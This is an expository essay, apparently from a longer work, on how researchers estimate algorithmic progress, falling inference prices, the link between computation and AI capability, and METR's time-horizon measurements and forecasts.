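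Developers tend to adopt new algorithms and buy more chips at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. The 2024 study also assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms on a given date. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this could bias the result considerably in either direction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the study, acknowledges that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.13 times a year. The essay also gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated from updated data.

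Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with scores on practical tests. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so they linked 38 of them into one scale, much as Nordhaus had linked his measures of computer speed. Their equation for the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once, 1,324 of them for 179 models. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that did.

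The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much a model gains from more computation, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta had trained models of several sizes in the same way, so any difference in capability should come from computation. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year:

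yearly gain in efficiency = *e*<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on just 12 Llama models, four in each generation. The first two generations give gains of 5× and 4× a year, while the third, Llama 3.1, gives 20×. Across all three, the intervals run from 1× a year, which means no progress, to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Without it, their estimate would be close to the upper end of the original interval from 2024.

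### Catching up with an earlier model

The highest estimate comes from a simpler method, used in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to those records. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a score falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of all the lines, with weights he chose by judgement, gives a fall of about 60-fold a year. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

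One comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* makes the paper's result easier to believe. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better, and took about a tenth of the computation to train. At that rate, training would become 40 times more efficient in a year. But the newer model takes more computation to run because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so part of the apparent saving in training is computation shifted to use.

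The individual lines are much less convincing. Their slopes range from a twofold fall each year to a 30,000-fold one, because a few models determine each line. If a laboratory uses far more computation than it needs to set a record, the next laboratory to match it will seem to have made a huge gain in efficiency. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million times. Dropping the two most suspicious models from MIRI's data lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

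### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Models compared | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | Models of all kinds | 3 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | The most capable at each date | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Score on an index of ten benchmarks | The cheapest to reach each score | 16–60 | 2–200 |

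Prediction error measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, which can greatly raise benchmark scores without making it better at predicting text. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at about 10 times on some science and mathematics tests. An estimate based on benchmarks counts some of this progress, so it should be higher than one based on prediction error. It may also be too high, because developers can prepare their models for well-known tests.

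Catching up to the best models is also easier than improving on them, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the original model, which distillation requires. The developer of the best model has no better model to copy, so the catch-up rate is better evidence of how soon competitors will match an ability than of how fast the best models improve. The lower estimates are therefore better suited to forecasting when AI will first do something.

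The third reason is that some algorithms save more computation when developers train models with more of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions on their own reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than two. All of them together reduced it 7.9-fold, far less than the 21.7-fold reduction from multiplying their separate gains.

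The exception was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computation as the LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. The gap was still widening at the largest sizes tested.

Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as an old one at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, and that this advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the new design is 320 times as efficient. A researcher comparing models from different years would see rapid algorithmic progress, even though no one had improved the algorithms since the new design was introduced.

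Extending their measurements to the typical large models of 2023, at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues got a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012:

| Source | Gain | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other inventions they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

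The second row refers to a 2022 correction to an earlier scaling law, which had led developers to make models too large and train them on too little text. This mistake became more expensive as models grew.

In this analysis, the yearly rate also depends on the starting point. A series of ever larger modern models becomes 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM. The same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with recent algorithms helps a forecaster who wants to know what developers have invented recently.

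The evidence for this account is still thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and had to extrapolate their LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. Using published results from real models, Ho and colleagues found that the transformer's gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by only about 7, with an interval of 3 to 46. Data may explain much of the remaining progress. Developers now filter their training text carefully and generate some of it with other models, and Epoch AI suspects that this has contributed more than new algorithms. It notes that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains that appear only at scale.

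### The falling price of a benchmark score

Prices provide another way to measure progress, since they are public and training compute often isn't. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied how much it costs to run a model that reaches a given score. They recovered price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used in Epoch AI's tests. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software.

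They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(price of running the test) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × time

The logit, log(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100 percent, where improvement is harder. Going from 90 to 95 percent counts as much as going from 50 to 68. The coefficient *c* shows how fast the price falls for models with the same score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table gives the yearly fall in price, with 90 percent intervals:

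| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 times (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 times (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7–32) | Too few models | Too few models |

The price of a closed model can fall because its owner accepts a smaller profit. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the mathematics test, prices for all models fell 2.5 times as fast as prices for open ones, which suggests competition had a large effect. On the science questions, the ratio was only 1.2. The intervals overlap so much that even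 the larger difference could be due to chance.

Gundlach and colleagues then divided by the improvement in hardware, but made a small mistake. Rahman had found that performance per dollar rises by 30 percent a year, which lowers the price of a fixed amount of computation by 23 percent. They read this as a 30 percent fall in price and divided by 1.43 instead of 1.30. With the correct divisor, the gain from algorithms would be about 3.5 times a year. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49 for chips, it would be 3.1. Both results are consistent with their conclusion of roughly 3 times a year.

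The choice of models matters more. When they included every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. They justify leaving out every model that was worse value than an earlier one by arguing that its developers were aiming for something else, such as speed. That is reasonable, but the exclusion also removes much of the evidence that could have shown slow progress.

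The efficiency of training models and the efficiency of running them can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, so that it takes less compute to run than a larger model of equal ability but more to train. A threefold gain in running models therefore doesn't confirm the threefold gain in training them.

Other studies of prices found much faster falls, mostly because they count the price per token. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses five times as many to answer a question, the answer costs only half as much. In MIRI's figures, the price per token falls by a median factor of 37 a year. Counting the whole cost gives a lower figure, though not always the same one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites a more recent estimate that the cost of reaching fixed scores in reasoning,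 mathematics and science falls by a factor of 13 a year.

A buyer usually cares about the price of a correct answer, which also depends on how often the model succeeds. If an attempt costs $1 and works a quarter of the time, each success costs $4 on average. Gundlach and colleagues report that Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues used this measure in 2025 and found that the price fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 a year on another. No single rate describes how fast AI work in general gets cheaper, since the rates differ this much even between two tests of the same subject.

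Progress has also been much faster for difficult work. Among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, the price of a given score fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. But the price of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. About half of the improvement on GPQA-Diamond over time disappears when the comparison holds the price of running the test constant, so some of what looks like better algorithms is more computation for each answer.

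### Shares of the growth in effective compute

With estimates for both kinds of progress, a forecaster can work out how much of the growth in effective compute comes from better chips. Training compute has grown about 5 times a year, of which chips supplied a factor of 1.49. If algorithms improve 3 times a year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times, and the share from chips is

log(1.49) / log(15) = 0.147

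| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute | Better chips | More spending and longer runs | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 15% | 45% | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 10% | 31% | 59% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to 101 percent.)

The last row uses the best guess from Epoch AI's essay. That estimate covers all stages of training and has an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times a year. The share from chips is 17 percent at the low end of the interval and 7 percent at the high end, so the large uncertainty about algorithms hardly affects the conclusion that chips supply a small part of the growth. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar result with rounder numbers. They multiply 1.5 for chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get total growth of 11.25 times, of which chips supply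 17 percent.

The boundary between the categories is less clear than the percentages suggest. FlashAttention, a widely used program for one of the main steps in a transformer, saves time by moving less data in and out of memory. It would ordinarily be called a better algorithm, but because it doesn't reduce the number of operations, it is counted here as chips running closer to their advertised speed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice environments for their models, but this money isn't counted as spending, and the resulting gains are counted as better algorithms.

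### How much algorithmic progress depends on computation

The multiplication treats algorithms and physical computation as if each would have grown at the same rate without the other. They would not have. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers could get most of the benefit of the transformer only by training larger models. They estimate that the inventions of the decade to 2023 saved a factor of about 20 for a model trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, compared with 3,360 for one trained with 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Growth in computation therefore multiplied the gain by 168:

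share of algorithmic progress that required more computation = log(168) / log(3,360) = 0.63

If the same fraction applies today, 63 percent of algorithmic progress should also be credited to the growth of physical computation, about a quarter of which comes from better chips. Chips would then account for about 20 percent of the growth in effective compute, rather than 12–15 percent. If all algorithmic progress depended on larger training runs, the share of chips would be 25 percent. That is still a minority of the growth, but the usual accounting may considerably understate the contribution of chips.

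Some progress doesn't need larger training runs. OpenAI trained its small open model gpt-oss-20b with about as much computation as GPT-3, and it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that algorithms improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. The comparison is good evidence because the two models used nearly the same physical computation. But OpenAI trained and experimented with much larger models in the years between them, so it doesn't show that the company could have made the improvement without more computation.

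Researchers also need computation to discover which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances and some small tests the team ran. The team found that the largest advances had needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has similarly said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory with few chips may also reject an idea that would have worked on a larger model, and this mistake is probably harder to notice.

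Final training runs use only a small share of research computing, which fits this account. But companies might buy computation for experiments because it is useful, even if clever researchers could manage with much less. Properly measuring how much progress depends on computing would require observing how much progress slows when researchers have fewer chips, and Epoch AI still lists the strength of this bottleneck as an open problem.

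The split between hardware and algorithms matters most for what happens if AI takes over AI research. Economists describe the returns to research with a number *r*, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>. If *r* is above 1, AI systems doing the research could improve their own algorithms fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, even with a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is below 1, progress would gradually slow. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

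Those estimates need correcting in both directions. Many are based on the assumption that algorithms improve threefold each year, and a higher rate would raise *r*. But they also count gains from larger training runs as results of research effort, which makes *r* too high. Epoch AI's essay concludes that runaway progress from software alone is less likely than its author had thought, though still possible, particularly if better data can replace larger training runs.

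Because algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware, a slowdown in chips would probably slow algorithms too. In the calculation based on Cotra's model, a halt in chip progress caused a delay of only a year because algorithms were assumed to keep improving threefold a year regardless. The delay would be longer if researchers had less computation for experiments and the transformer's advantage stopped growing because training runs stopped growing.

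## How well computation predicts measured AI ability

Forecasts based on chip prices assume that more computation produces more capable AI. Researchers have tested this by comparing programs' performance with the computation they used. More computation helps when everything else stays the same, but each further gain of the same size usually requires multiplying the computation again. Training compute has also become a poorer guide to the best models since 2024.

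### Five uses of computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and BP's search for oil. In each field they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The slope of the line is the gain from ten times as much computing:

| Field | Gain from 10 times the computing | Variation explained | Gain estimated from changes |
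|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 93 points |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 209 points |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 0.21°F |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 7.5 points |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | 43 percentage points more successes | 85% | 22 points |

Ten times as much computing raises a chess program's rating by 242 points, and a player with that lead over an opponent should score about 80 percent against them. But a 1,000-point gain takes about 14,000 times as much computing. In 2017 the US weather service's three-day temperature forecasts were wrong by 3.0°F on average, and halving that error would take about 35,000 times as much computing. If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, a forecaster with a fixed budget would have to wait 31 years to afford that increase. Thompson and colleagues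 therefore expected progress in many fields to slow if Moore's law ended.

Some of the data are limited. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing used. The oil result comes from one company out of four, because the records of the other three were too short or looked unreliable.

### The problem of shared time trends

A line relating computing power to chess ratings explains 88 percent of the variation in ratings, but this does not show that computing caused 88 percent of the improvement. Two series that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other. Computing power rose between 1957 and 2019, but so did the number of people who had worked on chess programs. Cinema ticket prices rose too, and a line based on them would probably also explain most of the variation.

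One remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. If computing makes programs better, ratings should rise most when computing power rises most. Comparing changes also removes the effect of anything that rises at a steady rate, like the ticket price. The last column of the table shows the results. The estimates for Go and protein folding hold up well, although only four changes were available for protein folding. The chess estimate falls by more than half and is barely distinguishable from zero. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, the effect could easily be due to chance.

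In chess, the choice of method changes the conclusion:

- growth in computing power: 38 percent a year, or 0.14 in base-10 logarithms
- gain implied by the trend: 0.14 × 242 = 34 rating points a year
- gain implied by the changes: 0.14 × 93 = 13 points a year
- actual improvement: 38 points a year

Computing therefore accounts for either 90 or 35 percent of the progress. The lower figure is probably too low, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Errors in the estimates of computing power also bias the measured effect toward zero, especially over short intervals.

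Experiments avoid the problem, and Thompson and colleagues relied on them to claim that computing causes the gains. Weather scientists, for example, can take a calculation that has to finish within an hour, let it run for two, and see whether the forecast improves. Experiments by chess enthusiasts show that both hardware and software matter. Old programs play much better on new machines, and a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov.

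A protein-folding experiment suggests that a trend across different programs can overstate the effect of computing alone. The Rosetta@home project gave a single program more computing to try more candidate structures for each protein. Ten times the computing raised the program's score by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, according to the table of results (the text gives 3 to 8 percent). The comparison between different programs had suggested a gain of 6.7 points for the same increase. The later programs in that comparison, including DeepMind's AlphaFold, used better methods as well as more computing. However, trying more candidates is only one way to use a larger computer, and AlphaFold's methods might have been impractical on a small one.

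### Computers and researchers

Researchers are the other obvious input to AI progress, and their number has also grown. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, included both inputs in a standard economic formula:

output = productivity × computing<sup>0.2</sup> × researchers<sup>0.8</sup>

The exponents come from industry accounts, not from a fit to AI progress. In US research organisations, about 80 percent of the value produced goes to employees, and in a competitive market an input's share of income should equal its exponent. With these exponents, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74 percent, while doubling computing raises it by only 15 percent. Computing still contributes a great deal because it has grown much faster than the number of researchers.

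The formula explained between 66 and 93 percent of the variation in six measures of output, including papers, patents, chess ratings and an index of 8,858 combinations of AI tasks and data sets. A close fit was likely, because the formula produces a smooth rising curve and most of the data also rose smoothly. The growth rate is a better test. If computing doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays the same, the formula predicts that output will double every ten years. Papers and patents grew at about that rate over the long run, but the measures of AI performance doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than predicted.

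Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing had risen, but their data could not show this because they counted every computer in the United States. The rise in Nvidia's revenue from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022 makes it plausible. Another weakness is that their growth rate for chess depends on their choice to treat every 400 rating points as one unit on a logarithmic scale. They also acknowledge that a few decades of annual figures, each close to the last, make a small sample.

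The formula is most useful as a warning about regressions on computing alone. If researchers matter as much as it implies, these regressions will wrongly attribute researchers' contributions to computing.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Researchers can compare many language models on the same tests. David Owen found in 2024 that training compute predicted average performance across a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict the next model's average score roughly, but not which tasks it will be able to do.

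Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether training compute predicts scores better than the calendar does. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earliest group, predicted the next group, and repeated this as they added later models. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either a rating from users who compared chatbots' answers or a common factor calculated from several benchmarks. These are the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points:

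| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through users' ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the most accurate forecasts of the best models' scores, probably because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger training runs. But when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all 38 models, training compute was more accurate, with a typical error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for release date. Companies release large and small models at the same time, and a forecast based on release date gives both the same score. Such forecasts also work only while the causes of progress keep growing as before, so they don't account for a slowdown in the growth of training compute. The test was also short, with some predictions reaching only two months ahead.

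Comparing models from the same period avoids the problem of shared trends. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Their regression allows efficiency to differ between three release periods and between major developers. The estimated effect of computation therefore comes from comparing models of different sizes from the same period and type of developer. Ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent.

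Even so, training compute predicts a particular model's ability poorly, although it predicts average ability fairly well. It explained only 32 percent of the variation across all the models, and 47 percent remained unexplained after the adjustments for period and developer. Within a single company, a model near the bottom of the efficiency range would have needed 41 times as much training compute to match a model near the top. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, training compute takes 2.3 years to increase that much.

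Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to training compute. The score rose from 30 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute, by their figures, rose 5,000-fold. That increase alone would have produced a larger gain than the one observed.

This result depends on two doubtful numbers. The first is the figure Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. It is an outside estimate and is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch lists. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, training compute would account for at most 88 percent of the gain. The second is the benefit from a tenfold increase in training compute, which they assumed was the same for large and small models. Among the larger models from major developers, the benefit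 was only about 60 percent as large, and using that rate lowers training compute's share of the gain to about half. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates and still found that training compute was the main cause of progress at the frontier, but the repeated analysis left out several of the largest models.

### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks soon become too easy, but METR's time horizon can cover a much longer period because it measures AI against the time people need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from choosing the right file in three seconds to software projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 attempts so that METR could time them, and each AI model tried each task about eight times. METR then fitted a curve to each model's results:

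chance of success = σ(*β* × (log(horizon) − log(time people need)))

As before, σ is an S-shaped curve, and *β* measures how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When a task takes people exactly as long as the model's horizon, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50 percent chance of success.

The time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), later reported a shorter doubling time of about four months, although the institute's figure is for an 80 percent success rate.

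| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 | 21 months |
| 50% time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.4 | 7 months |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 | 5 months |
| Time horizon, later readings | 8 | 4 months |

The time horizon has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, but this difference proves little by itself because nobody knows in advance how much a doubling of computation should lengthen the horizon. A better test is whether growth in the horizon and in training compute speeds up and slows down together, and recently it has not. The horizon's growth rate on a logarithmic scale rose by about 70 percent, while published estimates of training compute show no acceleration. Something other than larger training runs must have contributed, unless the secret training runs of 2026 were far larger than the trend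 implies.

### Forecasts for a slowdown in computing

If developers run short of money or chips, a forecaster needs to know how much AI progress would slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate this. It has three main assumptions:

- **Ability:** each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.
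- **Algorithms:** progress depends on the computation available for experiments, and researchers' work does not limit it.
- **Budgets:** training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research computing.

Together these make the growth of the horizon proportional to the growth of research computing, with both on a logarithmic scale:

growth of horizon = *γ* × (1 + *r*) × growth of research computing

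The factor *γ* measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and *r* is the return to research, as before. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454 and cite an *r* of 0.95 for OpenAI, so the multiplier is about 0.89. If compute doubled half as often, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. If budgets stopped growing and only chips kept improving, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the horizon would double only about every two years.

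One forecast of the delay uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing, as reported in September 2025. These imply growth close to the past rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. AI would reach a 50 percent chance of completing a month-long task in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend continued. It would reach an 80 percent chance seven years later than on the past trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

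OpenAI's computing and its models' time horizons both rose steadily from 2018 to 2025, so the correlation in the data behind the model could reflect a shared trend rather than an effect of computation. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, a method Ho, Denain and colleagues had used to isolate the effect of computation. After adjusting for the balance between parameters and data and allowing each family and test its own starting level, Whitfill and colleagues found that a single slope explained 95 percent of the remaining variation across both families.

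That slope is the source of the 0.454, and it allows a rough estimate of what training compute contributed directly to the growth in METR's time horizon:

- gain from 5 times the training compute: 5<sup>0.454</sup> = 2.1 times a year
- actual growth up to early 2025: 3.4 times a year
- share from training compute: log(2.1) / log(3.4) ≈ 60 percent
- share from better chips, which supply a quarter of the growth in training compute: about 15 percent

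If the horizon now grows eightfold each year, the shares fall to about 35 and 9 percent. Chips also contribute indirectly, by making experiments cheaper. However, most of the horizons for the two families are estimates from other benchmarks, and two families provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

The gains in both families also seemed to level off for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay for a week-long task rose from two years to seven. The assumption about algorithms could instead make the forecast delay too long, because researchers might find ways to make progress with fewer chips. In a version of the model that includes researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had grown 1.6 times a year, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Neither version lets AI systems take over the research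 and speed it up without more chips, which is the case that would most reduce the importance of a slowdown.

The recent acceleration affects the dates more than OpenAI's projected slowdown does. If the time horizon doubles every four months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it will reach a month of work (167 hours) in mid-2027. The slowdown would not delay that milestone because it is projected to begin later.

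### Better models from less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was clearly better at most difficult tasks, but Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5. If so, ranking the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, and its training total excludes this inference compute. Regressions on training compute therefore omit it too. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models for this reason. When they included those models, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on training compute. Pimpale and colleagues also left inference compute out of their forecasts and warned that the forecasts might be too low.

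The software around a model can matter as much as its training compute. In tests by Pimpale and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33 percent of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools. The best public system using the same model fixed 62 percent, with more elaborate instructions and often more inference compute. Training compute was the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference.

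Reasoning models may also explain why progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, later that year. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but developers were also improving their data and spending more on experiments, and we can't tell from a single speedup which of these mattered most.

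These cases weaken the link between training compute and ability more than the link between total computation and ability. Reasoning models still need chips, and developers use large amounts of computation to teach them to reason. The best predictor might be a combination of the computation used for training, experiments and inference. But companies publish little about any of these, and a forecaster who can combine them in any proportion can explain almost any result afterwards.

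### Limits of the tests

Benchmark designers can distort the comparison with people by choosing questions because current models fail them. METR's tasks avoid some of this, but they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment, than on other tasks that took people the same amount of time. Performance improved at a similar rate on both, which suggests that the measured rate of improvement is more reliable than the measured level of ability.

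The length of a model's time horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. On some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. At a doubling time of seven months, that difference equals 16 to 28 months of progress. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. A model's horizon for 80 percent success is only a fourth to a sixth as long as its horizon for 50 percent.

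Even the growth rate varies with the tasks. Using models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks (growth of about 6 times a year) and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified (about 37 times a year). They suspected that SWE-bench's time estimates, which assume a programmer who already knows the software, were too short for the easier tasks. A comparison with training compute could therefore give very different results depending on the test.

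By 2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails about half the time, and it has few that long. Until it adds more, an apparent slowdown or acceleration in the best models could be due to the choice of tasks rather than a change in ability. Timing people on longer tasks will be expensive. The human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total, which would cover only 15 attempts at a month-long task.
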